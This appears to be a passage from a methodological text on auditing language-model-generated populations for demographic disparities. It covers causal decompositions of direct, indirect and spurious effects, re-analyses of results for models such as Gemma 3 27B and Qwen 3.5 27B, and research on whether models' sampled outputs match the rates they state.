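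In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) use the argument against causal diagrams, which assume *modularity*, meaning that changing one causal link leaves the others unchanged. In a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate overall but not within departments, because they applied more often to competitive ones. The usual diagram makes sex a cause of department choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue instead that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social status.

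They compare this to being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what makes someone's religion Catholicism, so they are *constitutive* of it rather than effects of it. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be Catholic, but if the whole Church abandoned Mass, "Catholic" would mean something different. The same social patterns explain why discrimination is a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but does not commit that wrong, because earlobes don't determine anyone's standing in society.

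If this argument is right, the 7.0% in the worked example applies to a minority with the majority's education in a society where race would have a different meaning. The direct effect might not be −4.0 points in that society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also conclude that the distinction between direct and indirect effects can't determine what counts as discrimination. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), path-based methods allow effects through other attributes to count as discriminatory, but they still switch race between white and black at the top of a diagram.

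Researchers in causal fairness disagree about this objection. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) accepts much of it and leaves race out of its analysis, on the grounds that the assumptions about hidden differences between groups are not justified for race. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) argues that the effect of an unchangeable attribute is a valid idea and particularly useful for studying fairness.

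Another response breaks race into parts that could change. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes two versions of this approach. VanderWeele and Robinson recast questions about race as questions about factors that are easier to change, such as education and socioeconomic status. Sen and Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks", meaning a collection of separate parts.

*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes changing an attribute from changing how others perceive it. An audit with stated facts fits the second description well, because the auditor changes a word in the prompt rather than anyone's race. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", a legal form of discrimination. An audit that measures the effect of a label does not establish that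 the two are equivalent.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, argue that perceived race is as hard to separate from perceived names and education as race itself is from actual names and education. They propose treating race as a summary of lower-level features, much as red summarises crimson and scarlet. If a bird learns to peck at red objects, we can correctly explain a peck by saying that the object is crimson or that it is red. Neither explanation requires changing the colour while holding the shade fixed. Race and its constituents can likewise belong to separate causal models, and modularity has to hold only within each model.

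This works if different lower-level ways of changing race have similar effects, a condition that Mossé and colleagues call causal consistency. The condition may fail for résumés, where changing the name from "Greg" to "Jamal" may not have the same effect as changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university.

This reply is the most useful for an audit, because the auditor can test the condition by signalling race in several ways. If labels, names and universities all shift the output by similar amounts, "the effect of race" is a reasonable summary of this model's behaviour. Tonneau and colleagues' earlier finding that different cues shifted advice inconsistently suggests that the condition often fails. When it fails, the auditor should report the effect of a particular cue.

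Consistency still doesn't determine which facts the auditor should hold fixed. Mossé and colleagues regard that choice as partly a moral question. In their hypothetical hiring test, a man and a woman both wear skirts and make-up. The test holds clothing constant, but a critic could object that norms about clothing are part of gender and should vary with it.

In *PopResume*, Yu and colleagues treat differences that arise through education and experience as potentially justified by the job, and those that arise through names and addresses as unacceptable, although both are indirect effects. An auditor who holds education fixed should explain why the measured disparity should exclude differences that arise through education.

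## Tracing a changed gap to the model's outcome, mediator and demographic distributions

The direct, indirect and spurious effects each describe a single population. When a generated population has a different gap from the real one, the auditor also wants to know which of the model's mechanisms is responsible. The model could overstate marijuana use among minority characters, give them the wrong education and incomes, or make them too young. Plečko separates these possibilities by starting with a real survey and replacing one part of it at a time with the model's output.

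### Four datasets

| Stage | Race, age and sex | Education and income | Marijuana use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Survey | Survey | Survey |
| Outcome stage | Survey | Survey | Model |
| Mediator stage | Survey | Model | Model |
| Full stage | Model | Model | Model |

At the outcome stage, the prompt includes everything the survey recorded about a respondent except marijuana use, and the model fills in that detail in a story it writes. At the mediator stage, the prompt includes only race, age and sex. At the full stage, it includes only the population, adults in the United States in 2023. Plečko then estimates the three effects in each dataset and checks at which stage they change.

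The demographic, mediator and outcome columns could each come from real data or the model, which makes eight possible datasets. Plečko uses the four in which, if the model supplies one variable, it also supplies every variable later in the causal order. An auditor can produce these by prompting alone. A dataset with invented demographics but real marijuana habits would be harder to produce, because the auditor would have to estimate how real people similar to each invented person behave.

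### The decomposition theorem

Let r stand for the real population and m for the model, and list the sources in the order demographics, mediators, outcome. DE(r, r, m) is then the direct effect at the outcome stage. With the signs used in the previous section, the theorem states that

model gap − real gap = ΔDE + ΔIE + ΔSE

where each Δ is the change in one effect between the real data and the full stage. Each change is in turn the sum of three steps. For the direct effect,

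ΔDE = [DE(r, r, m) − DE(r, r, r)] + [DE(r, m, m) − DE(r, r, m)] + [DE(m, m, m) − DE(r, m, m)]

The brackets show how the direct effect changes when we switch to the model's distribution of the outcome, then of the mediators, then of the demographics. The indirect and spurious effects change in the same three steps, so nine numbers account for the whole difference between the two gaps.

An ordinary predictive program, such as a credit scorer, replaces only the outcome, so the mediator and demographic steps are zero. Any change it makes to a gap must come from its scoring rule. With a generator, any of the nine steps can contribute to the change.

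The sum holds by arithmetic, since the intermediate terms cancel whatever their values. The causal claim is that each step changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed explaining a change in a distribution this way, because causal mechanisms often change independently of one another. The last part of this section takes up the harder question of whether a language model's mechanisms change independently when the prompt changes.

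### How new mediators can move a direct effect

The education levels a model assigns can change the direct effect of race, meaning the effect that does not pass through education, because the direct effect is an average over people with different education levels.

Take the invented population from the previous section, in which 40% of the majority have a degree and being in the minority lowers marijuana use by four points at every level of education. Now let a model apply a different rule. Among its characters, being in the minority raises use by six points for people without a degree and lowers it by two points for people with one. At the outcome stage, the direct effect is

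0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−2) = +2.8 points

If the model gives degrees to only 10% of majority characters, the direct effect at the mediator stage is

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = +5.2 points

The rule linking race to marijuana hasn't changed, but the average now gives more weight to people without degrees, for whom race makes a larger difference. This shift comes from the majority's degrees, because the direct effect is defined as an average over the majority. If the model changed only the minority's education, the indirect effect would change but the direct effect would not.

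A spurious effect can likewise grow without any change in the groups' ages. In the same population, being young raises marijuana use by ten points, and the minority's larger share of young people adds two points to the gap. If a model's rule added 30 points for being young, the contribution to the gap would triple to six points, even with every age taken from the survey.

### The order of replacement

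The example also shows why the size of each step depends on the order in which the model's distributions replace the real ones. The direct effect moves from −4.0 points in the real population to +5.2 at the mediator stage, a change of 9.2 points. Under Plečko's order, 6.8 points of this are attributed to the outcome rule and 2.4 to the mediators. If the mediators were replaced first, they would account for none of the change, because the effect in the real population is −4 points at every level of education.

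| Order | Credited to outcome rule | Credited to mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome first | +6.8 | +2.4 |
| Mediators first | +9.2 | 0 |
| Average of the two | +8.0 | +1.2 |

The disputed 2.4 points arise only when the new rule and the new education levels occur together. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such an interaction to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. It would be arbitrary to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient was added last. On that view, the auditor should report the 2.4 points separately.

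Another option is to average over all possible orders, which gives what economists call Shapley values. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank forecasts, notes that every order accounts for the full difference, but each input's share can vary materially with the order, and averaging removes this dependence. Averaging requires more estimation, because with three mechanisms it needs all eight datasets, including the four that prompting alone can't produce.

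There is also no agreed natural order for replacing the distributions. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative to Shapley values that needs less computation and follows the causal order, replacing causes before their consequences. Here, it would replace demographics first and the outcome last, the reverse of Plečko's sequence. Plečko's order is convenient for prompting, but that doesn't make it the right way to divide an interaction among the distributions.

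To check a particular result, an auditor can reverse the order of just the mediators and the outcome. This requires one more dataset, which combines real demographics, the model's education and income, and real marijuana habits. The education and income come from the characters generated in the mediator stage, and a regression fitted to the survey can predict marijuana use for similar real people. This method works only if the survey contains enough people like the generated characters.

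Averaging over the majority is also a convention. If 10% of majority characters and 80% of minority characters had degrees, the rule in the example would give a direct effect of +5.2 points averaged over the majority and −0.4 averaged over the minority. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard way to split a gap into differences in people's characteristics and differences in outcomes given those characteristics. Using real and simulated data, they found cases where the choice of reference group substantively changed the conclusion.

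### Ten models and three surveys

Plečko applied the method to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They range in size from Gemma 3 4B, with 4 billion parameters, to Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion. The audit used three US surveys from 2023. Each model wrote 8,192 stories per survey for each generated stage, for a total of about 737,000 across the ten models.

The drug-use survey supplies the marijuana example. A health survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supplies a comparison of diabetes between the same racial groups, with education, income, body mass index and exercise as mediators. Census data supply a comparison of women's and men's pay among employed adults, with education, working hours and type of employer as mediators. These are the real effects, in percentage points with 95% margins of error:

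| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use, minority minus White | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Diabetes, minority minus White | +5.7 ± 2.0 | +2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 | +3.2 |
| Pay under $50,000, women minus men | +10.4 ± 1.9 | +0.3 ± 1.3 | +0.5 ± 2.7 | +11.2 |

A positive number means a worse outcome for the minority or for women. The diabetes gap of 3.2 points is the net result of much larger effects. The minority respondents have a higher risk, but they are also younger, which offsets most of it.

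Plečko labels each generated effect by comparing it with the real one. A model *amplifies* an effect if the generated effect has the same sign and is larger, *dampens* it if the generated effect has the same sign and is smaller, and *reverses* it if the sign changes. Three effects, three generated stages and three surveys give 27 comparisons per model.

| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
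|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |

### What the labels can support

These percentages almost certainly cover all nine real effects, including the two that favour the minority, although the paper describes them as shares of the effects that put the minority or women at a disadvantage. Those seven effects would give 21 labels per model, and no whole number out of 21 rounds to 7%, 15% or 44%. All nine effects would give 27 labels, and every figure in the table fits a whole number out of 27. If so, "amplified" can mean that a model exaggerated an advantage.

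The labels also don't account for margins of error. Three of the nine real effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero: the indirect effect on marijuana use and the indirect and spurious effects on pay. A model's effect can therefore be labeled a reversal when it is −0.1 points and the real effect is +0.2.

A model that reproduced all nine real effects exactly, with each estimate subject to the survey's own margin of error, would still get the signs of the three tiny effects wrong about a third of the time. Those three effects account for nine of the 27 labels, so the model would have about three reversals, or 11%. Five of the ten models have between two and four reversals. The other five have between six and twelve, which is harder to attribute to chance, especially for Qwen 3.5 27B.

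The amplification column is even less informative. When a model reproduces an effect faithfully, its estimate is as likely to be too large as too small, so the imaginary model would "amplify" about half its effects, and no real model in the table reaches half. Converted to counts, the 270 labels are 90 amplified effects, 126 dampened and 54 reversed, so if the models have a common tendency, it is to shrink disparities. An auditor could avoid these problems by testing whether each generated effect differs from the real one, and by using "reversed" only when both are clearly different from zero.

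### Do models from one developer resemble each other?

Plečko also treats each model's 27 effects as a signature and measures the distance between two models by adding up the absolute differences between their effects. The closest pair, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, come from different developers and are 0.35 apart, an average difference of 1.3 percentage points per effect. The two Llama models are 0.39 apart, the two Qwen models 0.62 and the two Gemma models 1.22.

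The average distance between models in the same family was 0.80, compared with 0.76 when Plečko shuffled the family labels at random (p = 0.62). The test therefore found no sign that models from the same family are more alike than others. The test could easily have missed such a similarity, because the ten models include only four same-family pairs, and Plečko cautions that its power is unknown.

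One of those pairs, DeepSeek-R1 32B and DeepSeek 7B, is doubtful because DeepSeek-R1 32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own larger model. The published average implies a distance of about 0.97 between the two, while DeepSeek-R1 32B is no more than 0.6 from Qwen 3.5 9B. Leaving out the DeepSeek pair lowers the within-family average to 0.74, which still gives no evidence of a family resemblance. Sampling error also adds to every distance. Two models with identical effects, each estimated to within two points, would appear about 0.3 apart, nearly as far as the closest pair in the study.

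Other research does find that lineage matters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models that share either their original training or their later instruction data, and found that models with the same original training were more alike than models with the same instruction data. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) compared 30 models on multiple-choice and other bias tests and reported distinct family patterns, such as Gemma models' tendency to decline to answer. Plečko's prompts require a definite value for every fact, so differences in how often models decline would barely show. The studies measure different things, and Plečko's null result is too weak to contradict the others.

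### Gemma 3 27B on marijuana use

The staged datasets are most useful for following a single model. For Gemma 3 27B, the effects on marijuana use are as follows:

| Stage | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Outcome stage | −1.8 ± 2.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | +3.7 ± 3.0 | +0.8 |
| Mediator stage | +4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | +10.6 |
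| Full stage | −1.0 ± 8.3 | +1.0 ± 4.9 | +5.8 ± 8.9 | +5.8 |

Among real people of the same age, sex, education and income, minority adults use less marijuana than majority adults. When Gemma generates only the outcome, this direct effect shrinks towards zero by 2.0 points, but the change is within the margin of error (± 3.3). When Gemma also generates education and income, the direct effect clearly shifts, rising by 6.1 points (± 4.0) and becoming positive. The model then reports more marijuana use for minority characters than for comparable majority characters, which Plečko interprets as a stereotype that contradicts the survey.

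Taken alone, an estimate of +4.3 with a margin of 2.9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study estimated 270 effects. If all of them were truly zero, chance would still put about one this far from zero. The evidence that Gemma differs from the survey is much stronger. Its direct effect at the mediator stage is 8.1 points above the real one, with a margin of about 3.4, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large, even across 270 effects. So the data support the claim that Gemma loses the real pattern more strongly than the claim that it reverses it.

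At the full stage, the direct effect falls back to −1.0, with a margin of 8.3 points. The interval from −9.3 to +7.3 contains both the real effect and the stereotyped one, so the estimate is too imprecise to establish that the stereotype disappears when Gemma writes whole people. At this rate, matching the precision of the mediator stage would take about eight times as many stories, or 67,000.

Weak overlap is a likely reason for the wide margin, since a model that generates its own demographics may produce few minority and majority characters with similar lives. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, which uses the same kind of estimator, shows how large the resulting errors can be. In one of its tests with Gemma 4 31B, the average error in the gap was 1,076 percentage points, an impossible figure that the paper traces to a single unstable estimate. An auditor should check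 overlap before interpreting the full stage.

The three generated values of the indirect effect are labeled as two reversals and one amplification, although none is distinguishable from zero. Both reversals are among the seven in Gemma's row of the table.

The spurious effect grows by 1.9 points in the outcome step and 2.9 in the mediator step, then shrinks by 0.9 in the demographic step, when the model first generates ages. These estimates suggest that the growth comes from how Gemma links age and sex to the mediators and outcome. An auditor who saw only the full-stage figure might have attributed it to the ages Gemma generates. However, the margins of error for the three steps are 3.2, 4.4 and 9.5 points, so none is significant by itself.

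### Qwen 3.5 27B on diabetes

Qwen 3.5 27B has the most reversals, and its results on diabetes are the clearest in the study. In the survey, the direct effect is +5.7 points, meaning that minority adults have a higher rate of diabetes than the recorded mediators explain. Replacing only the outcome with Qwen's lowers the direct effect by 5.6 points (± 2.9) to +0.2 (± 2.1), so when the prompt describes real respondents in full, changing their racial group makes almost no difference to how often Qwen assigns them diabetes.

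By the full stage, the direct effect is −1.8 (± 1.6). Plečko calls this a significant reversal. It is significant by the usual standard, but about seven of the 270 effects would be this far from zero by chance. The real effect has disappeared beyond reasonable doubt, but the evidence for a small effect in the opposite direction is weak.

The indirect effect follows a different course:

| Stage | Indirect effect | Change from previous stage |
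|---|---|---|
| Real | +2.7 ± 1.3 | |
| Outcome stage | +3.2 ± 1.3 | +0.5 ± 1.8 |
| Mediator stage | −0.1 ± 1.8 | −3.3 ± 2.2 |
| Full stage | −6.3 ± 1.5 | −6.2 ± 2.4 |

When Qwen is given real data on education, income, weight and exercise, it reproduces the real indirect effect well. When it generates those details itself, they no longer raise minority characters' risk of diabetes. When it also generates the demographics, the indirect effect becomes strongly negative, meaning that the details generated for minority characters lower their risk relative to those generated for the majority. This effect is more than eight standard errors from zero, too large to attribute to chance.

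The spurious effect starts at −5.2 points because the minority respondents are younger. It weakens to −1.8 with Qwen's outcomes, returns to −4.8 with its mediators, and ends at −1.6 (± 3.3). Together, the changes in the three effects turn a real gap of +3.2 points into one of −9.7. A health planner who used Qwen's population would direct diabetes services to the wrong group, and correcting only the model's diabetes rule wouldn't fix the gap.

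### Newer models

All ten models are now well behind the best available. The later study of causally fair generation tests some newer models on the same three surveys and on a synthetic population with known effects, but it doesn't separate the outcome, mediator and demographic steps. The table gives the average error in each effect, in percentage points, when a plain prompt let the model choose every attribute. The last row, calculated from the study's reference values, shows the errors of a generator that produces no disparities.

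| Model | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.1 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| No disparities | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The two newest models do little better on direct effects than a generator that treats every group identically, and the older Llama 3 8B does best. A quarter of each average comes from a synthetic population whose effects no model could have learned, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to all of them. The study also generated each dataset only once.

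When the prompt included probabilities estimated from the reference data, Qwen3.8 27B's average error in the gap fell from 5.1 points to 1.8. But the error in the direct effect fell only to 5.5 points, and the error in the spurious effect rose to 4.6. The gap was nearly right because errors in different effects cancelled out. An auditor who checked only the gap would have concluded that adding the probabilities had largely corrected the model's errors.

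### When changing the prompt changes the mechanism

The decomposition assumes that the model uses the same outcome rule at all three generated stages. For a 40-year-old Hispanic man with an associate degree and a given income, it should generate marijuana use equally often whether the prompt supplied the degree and income or the model did. But at the outcome stage the prompt specifies the degree, while at the later stages the model writes it in the same story as the outcome, perhaps in a different order.

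A language model doesn't have to be consistent in this way, because its answers to different prompts may not fit a single joint distribution. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) points out that the order in which the variables appear can also change the probabilities. Its method repeatedly redraws one variable at a time, with the others in random order, and settles on a compromise between the model's conflicting answers. This compromise might describe the model better than any one prompt does, but it wouldn't describe what a user gets from a single request.

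The size of some steps is another reason for caution. Gemma's direct effect rose by 6.1 points when the model generated education and income. In the simple example with two levels of education, a 30-point change in the majority's share of graduates could produce this rise only if the effect of race differed by about 20 points between graduates and non-graduates. Income could also contribute, so a rise this large is possible. Qwen's indirect effect on diabetes fell by 6.2 points when only the demographics were supposed to change, which would require the indirect effect to vary a great deal with age or sex. In both cases, the model may instead have followed a different rule under the new prompt.

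An auditor can test this with the data already collected. Among characters with the same race, age, sex, education and income, the rate of marijuana use should be the same at every generated stage, apart from sampling error. Education and income should have the same distribution at the mediator and full stages among characters with the same race, age and sex. If these checks fail, the steps still show how the output changes from one prompt to the next, but the auditor can't attribute a step to the mediators or the demographics alone.

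The auditor could keep the outcome rule fixed by making a second call for each person. After the model has written a person's education and income, the new request would state them as known facts and ask only for marijuana use, with the same wording as at the outcome stage. Any difference from the outcome stage would then come from the new education and income, while any difference from the original mediator stage would measure the effect of writing everything in one story. However, only the one-call version shows what ordinary users would read.

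## Testing whether the samples reflect what the model knows

If a generator's answers depend on how the auditor asks, a gap in its stories may come from the request rather than from anything general the model learned about society. An auditor can investigate this by asking for the same information in another form. For an audit's purposes, a model *knows* a distribution if some request reliably produces the right figures, even if the stories it writes don't follow them.

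### Three ways to ask for one rate

An auditor may want a model's estimate of the share of 16-year-olds who have used marijuana. The auditor can collect the model's stories about 16-year-olds and count the characters who have used the drug. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) use two other methods in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*.

In the multiple-choice method, the prompt asks "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" and lists A (yes) and B (no). As with Plečko's annotator, the software reads the probability of each letter. In the paper's example these are 0.01 and 0.03, so

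P(yes) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%

and P(no) is 75%. Because models can favour a particular letter, the software repeats this with the labels swapped and averages the results.

The 25% doesn't show how unlikely both letters were before the division. Their combined probability was 4%, so the model would have begun its reply with something else 96% of the time. An auditor should report the 4% next to the 25%. The question also has no true answer, because it asks about an unspecified "person aged 16". The 25% could therefore reflect uncertainty about which answer the questioner wants, rather than a frequency among teenagers.

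The third method is to ask the model for the probability directly. The model chooses among 22 options: 0%, twenty bands of five percentage points each, and 100%. The software takes the most probable option and records the middle of the band, so "0%–5%" becomes 2.5%.

### Ten datasets and 169 tasks

Plečko and colleagues compared the answers with ten US datasets, which cover health, drug use, income, education, household finances, political views, occupations and arrests. The 75 low-dimensional tasks ask how one variable depends on another, such as marijuana use by age. The 94 high-dimensional tasks ask about a yes-or-no outcome given two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, sex and income. These are the best average scores out of 100:

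| Method | Low-dimensional tasks | High-dimensional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 | 17 |
| Stated probability | 41 | 33 |

These models score roughly twice as high when they state a probability as when they answer multiple-choice questions, so an auditor who used only multiple choice would underestimate what they know. Scores are low with both methods, though. Plečko later used stories to audit five of the models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 8B.

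Access to better information didn't reliably help. Plečko and colleagues trained two small models on 2,500 invented life stories whose facts came from real respondents to the drug-use survey. Both models' stated probabilities scored zero on that survey's high-dimensional tasks before and after the training. GPT-4.1 was allowed to search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, eight of them about marijuana use, and it scored zero on all 11 again.

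### Why the overall mean scores 46

The benchmark first measures how far the model's answers are from the survey's:

distance = Σ P(x) × Σ |P(y | x) − M(y | x)|

Here P is the survey's distribution, M is the model's, *x* is a group and *y* an answer. The score is then

score = 100 × (1 − distance / baseline distance)

with negative scores raised to zero. For a yes-or-no outcome, the baseline is the better of two uninformed answers: 50% for everyone, or whichever of 0% and 100% matches the more common outcome. Answers within the survey's own sampling error get full marks.

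In an invented example, two groups of equal size have true rates of 10% and 30%. The better baseline is 0% for everyone.

| Answers for the two groups | Gap (true gap: 20 points) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% and 20% (the overall mean) | 0 | 50 |
| 15% and 25% | 10 | 75 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 | 50 |
| 30% and 50% | 20 | 0 |

Always answering with the overall mean earns half marks because it gets the general level right. This strategy scored 46 on the 63 high-dimensional tasks that Plečko and colleagues used to compare closed models with open ones. They note that if 46 counted as zero, every model they tested would score close to zero.

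This result weakens the case for using these models as a source of statistics. But the constant answer has the advantage of using the survey's true mean, which the models had to supply themselves. The last two rows of the table show that a model can score low and still know the gap. A model that overstates both rates by 20 points scores zero even though it gets the gap exactly right. The benchmark therefore tests whether models know the rates, so an auditor of disparities would have to recalculate the results for differences between groups.

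The five-point bands are also too coarse for many audits. The real racial difference in monthly marijuana use is about 1.8 points, but the stated gap is zero if both groups' rates fall in the same band and usually five points if they fall in neighbouring bands. An auditor should ask for a percentage with a decimal place instead of a band.

### Models that state one distribution and sample another

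*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three methods on surveys of political and cultural opinions and of interest in books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, where zero is a perfect match.

| Model | Probabilities of answer letters | Thirty answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
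|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

All three models' letter probabilities did worse than giving every option the same probability, which would have scored 0.363. Part of the difference between the last two columns comes from sampling error. Thirty draws from the true distribution would still be 0.115 away from it on average, while stated percentages have no sampling error.

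These models are old, but later research found the same pattern with much larger samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions as 100 different people, one call per person. The distance between the pooled answers and the real distribution was 0.46. Asking the model for the percentages directly, with one call per question, cut the distance to 0.22. Basing the simulated people on each question's real respondents didn't help, so the wrong mix of people can't explain the result.

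When the prompt itself specified a 70/30 split between two answers, GPT-4o gave the first answer every time. Its score for that answer was 14.75 higher than for the other. By the temperature formula, restoring the split would take

T = 14.75 / ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 17

while the provider's maximum is 2. Such tests say nothing about knowledge of society, because the prompt contains the answer. They isolate the sampling, which failed.

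The same researchers repeated the test on five more models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With one answer per call, the distance from the requested distribution exceeded 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task. When the models wrote twenty answers in one reply, the distance never exceeded 0.05. The severity varied widely between models. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always answered 47, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time.

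### What post-training changes

A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a *base model*. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This *post-training* can narrow the answers, as a standard formula set out by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, makes clear:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

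The reward measures how much the training favours an answer, and a larger β lets the model move further from the base model. Suppose a base model gives 60% of its characters a bachelor's degree and 40% a high-school diploma, and raters slightly prefer the more typical story, by 0.1 on the reward scale. The share with a degree then rises to 80% if β is 10 and to 97% if β is 30.

Raters may well have such a preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the lost variety to *typicality bias*, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. This would also explain why training doesn't distort the percentages that models state. Training a model to give its best answer does no harm when the question is about a rate, which has one best answer, but a request for a person has many good answers, and a model that always gives the best one produces the same person each time.

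Experiments on base models support the link with post-training. In the study that tested GPT-4o's 70/30 split, the average distance from requested distributions rose at each stage of OLMo 2's training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 at the end. For Qwen2.5 it rose from 0.203 to 0.540, but it was 0.168 in a version with extra training on code and no instruction training. The prompts for the base models included three worked examples, while those for the instruction-trained models included none, which could have affected the comparison. The researchers therefore blended the base and instruction-trained Qwen2.5 weights in varying proportions and used the same prompt throughout. The distance still rose with the share of instruction-trained weights, from 0.198 to 0.459.

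On the high-dimensional tasks in Plečko and colleagues' benchmark, however, instruction-trained models did as well as their base versions or better. This is compatible with the earlier finding if post-training preserves the model's knowledge but distorts its samples. The benchmark could also miss a decline, because a model that already scores zero can't score lower. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, post-training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. The variety of stories about women rose by only 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage, with no statistically significant gain after the later ones. An auditor can't assume that post-training narrows every kind of output, or affects all groups equally.

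Models may not always retain their knowledge through post-training either. Dierking and colleagues trained three models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly every new question. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer matched it. Training them only to recognise the matching answers restored much of the ability. Commercial post-training is far less one-sided, so these results show that the loss is possible but don't show how common it is.

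Two other factors could make the rates in the stories differ from the model's stated rates. One is a bias toward respectable answers. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini's simulated voters shifted toward the socially desirable option on most questions, and nearly all of them gave the same answer on drug addiction, where real voters were divided. A model with this bias might write too few marijuana users in every group, and if the bias were stronger for some groups than others, it would also change the gap between them.

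Training a model to show a wider range of people can also make its samples differ from what it knows. The AP-Bench models that wrote mostly female chief executives might still, if asked, correctly state what share of real executives are women. Their stories would then reflect a choice about whom to depict, which the developer made or the models picked up in training, and would be poor evidence of what the models had learned about business.

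Developers can also train for variety directly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, but the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. They then trained it with a reward for answers that were too rare in a batch and a penalty for ones that were too common, and the probability fell to 4.1%. A reward that scores each answer separately can't correct this error, because neither heads nor tails is a wrong answer on a single toss.

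*Verbalized sampling* needs no training. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), it prompts a model for several responses and their probabilities. The software can then draw one of the responses. An auditor who used this method would learn more about the range of people a model can describe, but less about the person it would describe to an ordinary user.

### Where generated surveys do well

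Models reproduce some real differences between populations. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate health-survey records for adults in Colorado and Mississippi, using prompts that contained no statistics. In both models' records, Coloradans were healthier than Mississippians, as in the real survey, but the gap was slightly too large.

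The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated samples and the real survey, averaged over 14 variables, was between 0.022 and 0.046, depending on the model and state. It was near zero for sex and 0.009 for exercise, but 0.129 for health insurance. Both models greatly underestimated the share of people with no insurance. Gemini's samples had too many people on employers' plans, and GPT-4.1's had too many on Medicaid.

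This is good evidence that the models know something about both states. It is weaker evidence about the stories they write, because the prompt resembled a request for statistics. Anderson and colleagues told the models to use their knowledge of the survey and to make the distributions realistic. They also collected 75 records per reply, and Robinson's experiments showed that generating several records in one reply can improve the distribution of each variable while distorting the relationships between variables.

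Generated answers can also rank groups correctly. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave four models the profiles of real Europeans and asked for their attitudes to artificial intelligence. On the broader questions, several models got much of the order of age and education groups right, although their averages could be well off. The models had more trouble reproducing attitudes to specific uses of AI at work. These results give an audit more support for claiming which group scores higher than for claiming how large the gap is.

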